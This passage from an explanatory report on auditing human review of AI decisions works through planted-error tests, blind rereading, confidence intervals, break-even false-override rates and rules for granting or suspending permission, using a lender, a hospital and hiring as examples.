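Planting errors can also change how well people detect them. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a T or an O among similar letters. When the researchers planted extra examples of only one letter and gave feedback on them, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. If the tester plants only misread payslips, the officers may get better at catching those but still miss errors about irregular income. The tester should therefore plant the kinds of errors the software makes, in roughly the same proportions.

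The improvement is welcome, but it may fade when the planting stops. Planting a few errors every week is therefore better than holding a single examination, and a catch rate measured this way is good evidence only while the planting continues.

### Rereading real decisions

Planted errors test only for mistakes the tester knows about. To look for others, outside lenders can reread a sample of the officers' real files blind, as they would to estimate the system's error rate.

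These blind second readings alone would be a slow way to measure the catch rate. If the software is wrong 5% of the time, readers would have to read about 2,000 recommended refusals to find 100 wrong ones, which would take about 267 hours at eight minutes each. If readers also wrongly dispute 3% of the 1,900 correct refusals, they add 57 false errors to the 100 real ones, so another reader should settle each disagreement.

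An option that takes less work is to have readers recheck 400 overrides and 400 refusals that the officers upheld, mixed together so that the readers can't tell which are which. Suppose the officers override 6% of recommended refusals, and the readers agree with half of those overrides and find that 2% of the upheld refusals were wrong. Out of every 1,000 recommended refusals, the officers then corrected about 30 wrong ones and missed about 19, for a catch rate of roughly 60%. This estimate is rough because it depends on only about eight wrong refusals among the 400 upheld. But if the same officers caught 90% of the planted errors, those errors were probably easier to catch than real ones, or recognisable as plants.

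Some second readings will also show that the lender wrongly refused a real applicant, and the lender should reopen those cases. The hospital has to reread its scans within hours for any correction to help the patient.

### How much a result proves

If the officers catch 60 of 100 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate is about 50% to 69%. The interval allows for luck in the choice of files.

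| Planted errors | Caught | 95% interval for the catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 39% to 78% |
| 100 | 60 | 50% to 69% |
| 400 | 240 | 55% to 65% |

Even if officers catch 60 out of 60 in a test, the gatekeeper can't rule out a miss rate of about 5%.

The gatekeeper should decide in advance how to treat this uncertainty. If the lender has promised a catch rate of at least 80%, catching 80 out of 100 is weak support, because the true rate is about as likely to be below 80% as above it. The officers would have to catch at least 88 for the whole interval to be above 80%.

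With 100 planted errors, each of the four officers sees only about 25. An officer who catches 15 of them could have a true catch rate anywhere from 41% to 77%. The lender can therefore use the test to judge the team, but the results are a poor basis for disciplining one person. Officers may accept secret testing more readily if the lender promises not to use the results for discipline.

### Whether the review removes more errors than it adds

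The catch rate and the false-override rate together determine whether the review helps. Let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-override rate. The share of decisions that are wrong after review is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

The left-hand term counts the errors officers miss, and the right-hand term counts those they introduce. Suppose 5% of the lender's 300 recommended refusals are wrong, and officers catch 60% of these but also overturn 3% of the correct ones. The error rate after review is 0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.03 = 4.85%, compared with 5% without review. The lender is paying four salaries to prevent about one wrong decision every two days.

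| False-override rate | Errors corrected per day | Errors added per day | Wrong decisions left per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| 1% | 9 | 2.85 | 8.85 |
| 3% | 9 | 8.55 | 14.55 |
| 5% | 9 | 14.25 | 20.25 |

The review breaks even when the errors corrected equal the errors added, so that ec = (1 − e)f. This gives

f = ec ÷ (1 − e) = 0.03 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 3.2%

Measuring *f* precisely enough to compare it with 3.2% takes a lot of work. If officers overturn 30 out of 1,000 correct refusals, the interval still runs from 2.1% to 4.3%. The gatekeeper can more easily check whether more than half of the overrides are right, since review reduces the number of errors only if they are. Rereading 400 overrides estimates that share to within about five percentage points. In the example the share is 51%, which a sample of 400 can't distinguish from half, but when the share is that close to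 half, review hardly changes the number of errors.

Whether the review is worth having also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a wrong approval does twice as much harm as a wrong refusal, the officers' 8.55 wrong approvals a day outweigh the nine wrong refusals they correct, and the review does more harm than good. If a wrong approval does half as much harm, the review is clearly worth having.

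At the hospital, the difference can be much larger. Suppose the software calls 1,000 scans clear and five of them show a bleed. Radiologists find three of the five but order unnecessary second scans for 30 other patients. They have added ten times as many errors as they removed, but the review is still worthwhile because missing a bleed is surely more than ten times as bad as an unnecessary scan.

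The gatekeeper should set these weights before anyone sees the results. It shouldn't leave them to the lender alone, because the lender loses money on a bad loan but may lose very little by refusing a good customer.

### Costs, disputed answers and small deployers

The lender can afford the test. If three outside lenders each read 150 closed files to prepare the planted errors, and one reader rereads 800 real decisions, the work takes about 167 hours at eight minutes a file. At an assumed $100 an hour, that costs roughly $17,000, or about 5% of what the lender pays its officers in a year. Designing the test and settling disagreements would cost extra. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by using a test where a checklist doesn't give a clear result. It also makes sense to do the staffing calculation first, because if officers have only 20 seconds per file, that is enough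 to show they aren't reading the files, without planting errors.

Reviews of hiring decisions are harder to test because experts may disagree about who should get the interview, as with the shortlist of three women and four men. A tester can still plant factual errors, such as a score that overlooks a required licence clearly listed on the CV.

For everything else, the tester could give similar managers the same invented CV with different scores. If 70% of the managers who see a green score invite the candidate, and 20% of those who see a red score do, the score is changing their decisions. The tester doesn't need to know who the best candidate is to see this. The test measures how much managers defer to the software, but not whether they are wrong to do so. The employer still has to compare selection rates to find discrimination. The ICO expects employers that automate recruitment decisions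 to review them for bias every month, according to Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*.

Small deployers don't have enough cases for a test of this size. A credit union that refuses five people a day could hide perhaps one planted error a week, and would need almost two years to reach 100. Twenty credit unions that use the same software could take five planted errors each and pool the results. The pooled catch rate would be a poor guide to any one credit union, but the test could still expose the worst. Officers who normally catch 60% of errors would miss all five only about 1% of the time, so a credit union whose officers miss all five deserves a closer look.

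### Turning results into permission

| What the gatekeeper knows | Decision |
|---|---|
| The deployer refuses a test, its reviewers have no time to read the files, or its review does more harm than good | Refuse permission that depends on human review |
| The review looks plausible, but nobody has tested it | Allow a limited trial |
| An outside test supports the claim | Permit, with retained logs and repeat tests |
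| Mistakes would do little harm and are easy to reverse | Permit on the deployer's claim alone |

A failed test doesn't prove that the AI system is bad. If the law allows it, the gatekeeper can still consider permitting the system based on the AI system's own record, but the deployer should stop presenting its reviewers as a safeguard against errors.

In a limited trial, the lender might use the software for a tenth of its applications and decide the others as before. The software would recommend about 30 refusals a day, and to protect applicants, a blind second reader could check all of them in four hours, before any letter goes out. Over 60 working days, the trial would cover 1,800 recommended refusals, about 90 of them wrong if the error rate is 5%. The gatekeeper would then have an estimate of the catch rate based on the software's own errors. The trial should end on a fixed date unless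 the gatekeeper extends it, because otherwise the lender has no reason to hurry with the results.

Full permission should also expire, perhaps after a year. The lender would have to keep each decision's log and supporting documents at least until the next test, so that an outsider can reread them. Langer and colleagues leave open how often deployers should repeat such tests. Planting two errors a week would provide about 100 a year without a special exercise.

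The gatekeeper also has to make sure the deployer submits its results. GAO found that almost 14% of American airports submitted no data on planted images in 2013, partly because of problems with new X-ray machines. TSA later issued new procedures and began sending its regions monthly reports, according to a GAO follow-up. A gatekeeper should treat a missing result as a failed test unless the deployer has a good explanation, because otherwise a lender could easily hide a bad month by not reporting it.

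### When to suspend permission

Some changes make an old test result irrelevant. The permission should list them and say what happens after each one.

| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| New model, new data source or different cut-off score | Rerun the stored test files before release, then plant errors of the new kinds |
| Refusals rise from 300 to 450 a day, cutting the time per file from 4.8 minutes to 3.2 | Add officers or hold the excess refusals until someone has time to read them |
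| Half of the officers leave | Second readings of the new officers' refusals until they have taken the test |
| Officers catch fewer than 10 of 25 planted errors in a quarter | Pause refusals based on the software and investigate |
| Logs are missing, or a manager has warned officers about the test | Suspend until an outsider has repeated the test |

The threshold of 10 out of 25 is a compromise. If the true catch rate is still 60%, officers will fall below the threshold in only about 1% of quarters. If the rate has dropped to 30%, they will fall below it in about 81% of quarters. A smaller drop, to 50%, would put them below it in only about 11% of quarters, so the gatekeeper should also check the yearly total.

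Even an improvement in the software can require a new test. Suppose an update cuts the lender's error rate from 5% to 1%, while the officers still catch 60% of errors and overturn 3% of correct refusals. The error rate after review is now 3.4%, more than three times the rate without the officers. The break-even false-override rate has fallen from 3.2% to 0.6%. The lender will be tempted to worry less when a provider announces a more accurate model, but it should retest its officers.

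A suspension can be limited to some uses of a system. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, a hospital's clinical lead suspends the AI only for the affected conditions and reports the problem to the vendor. The lender could similarly stop using the software for self-employed applicants if its officers keep missing errors about irregular income.

A complete suspension could harm applicants too. At eight minutes each, 1,000 applications take 133 hours, a day's work for about 22 officers with six productive hours each. The lender has four, so most applicants would have to wait. If the problem is limited to wrong refusals, the lender could continue to approve loans and hold only the 300 recommended refusals for a full reading by hand. That takes seven officers, as the staffing calculation showed, and the lender should have arranged for the extra three before receiving permission.
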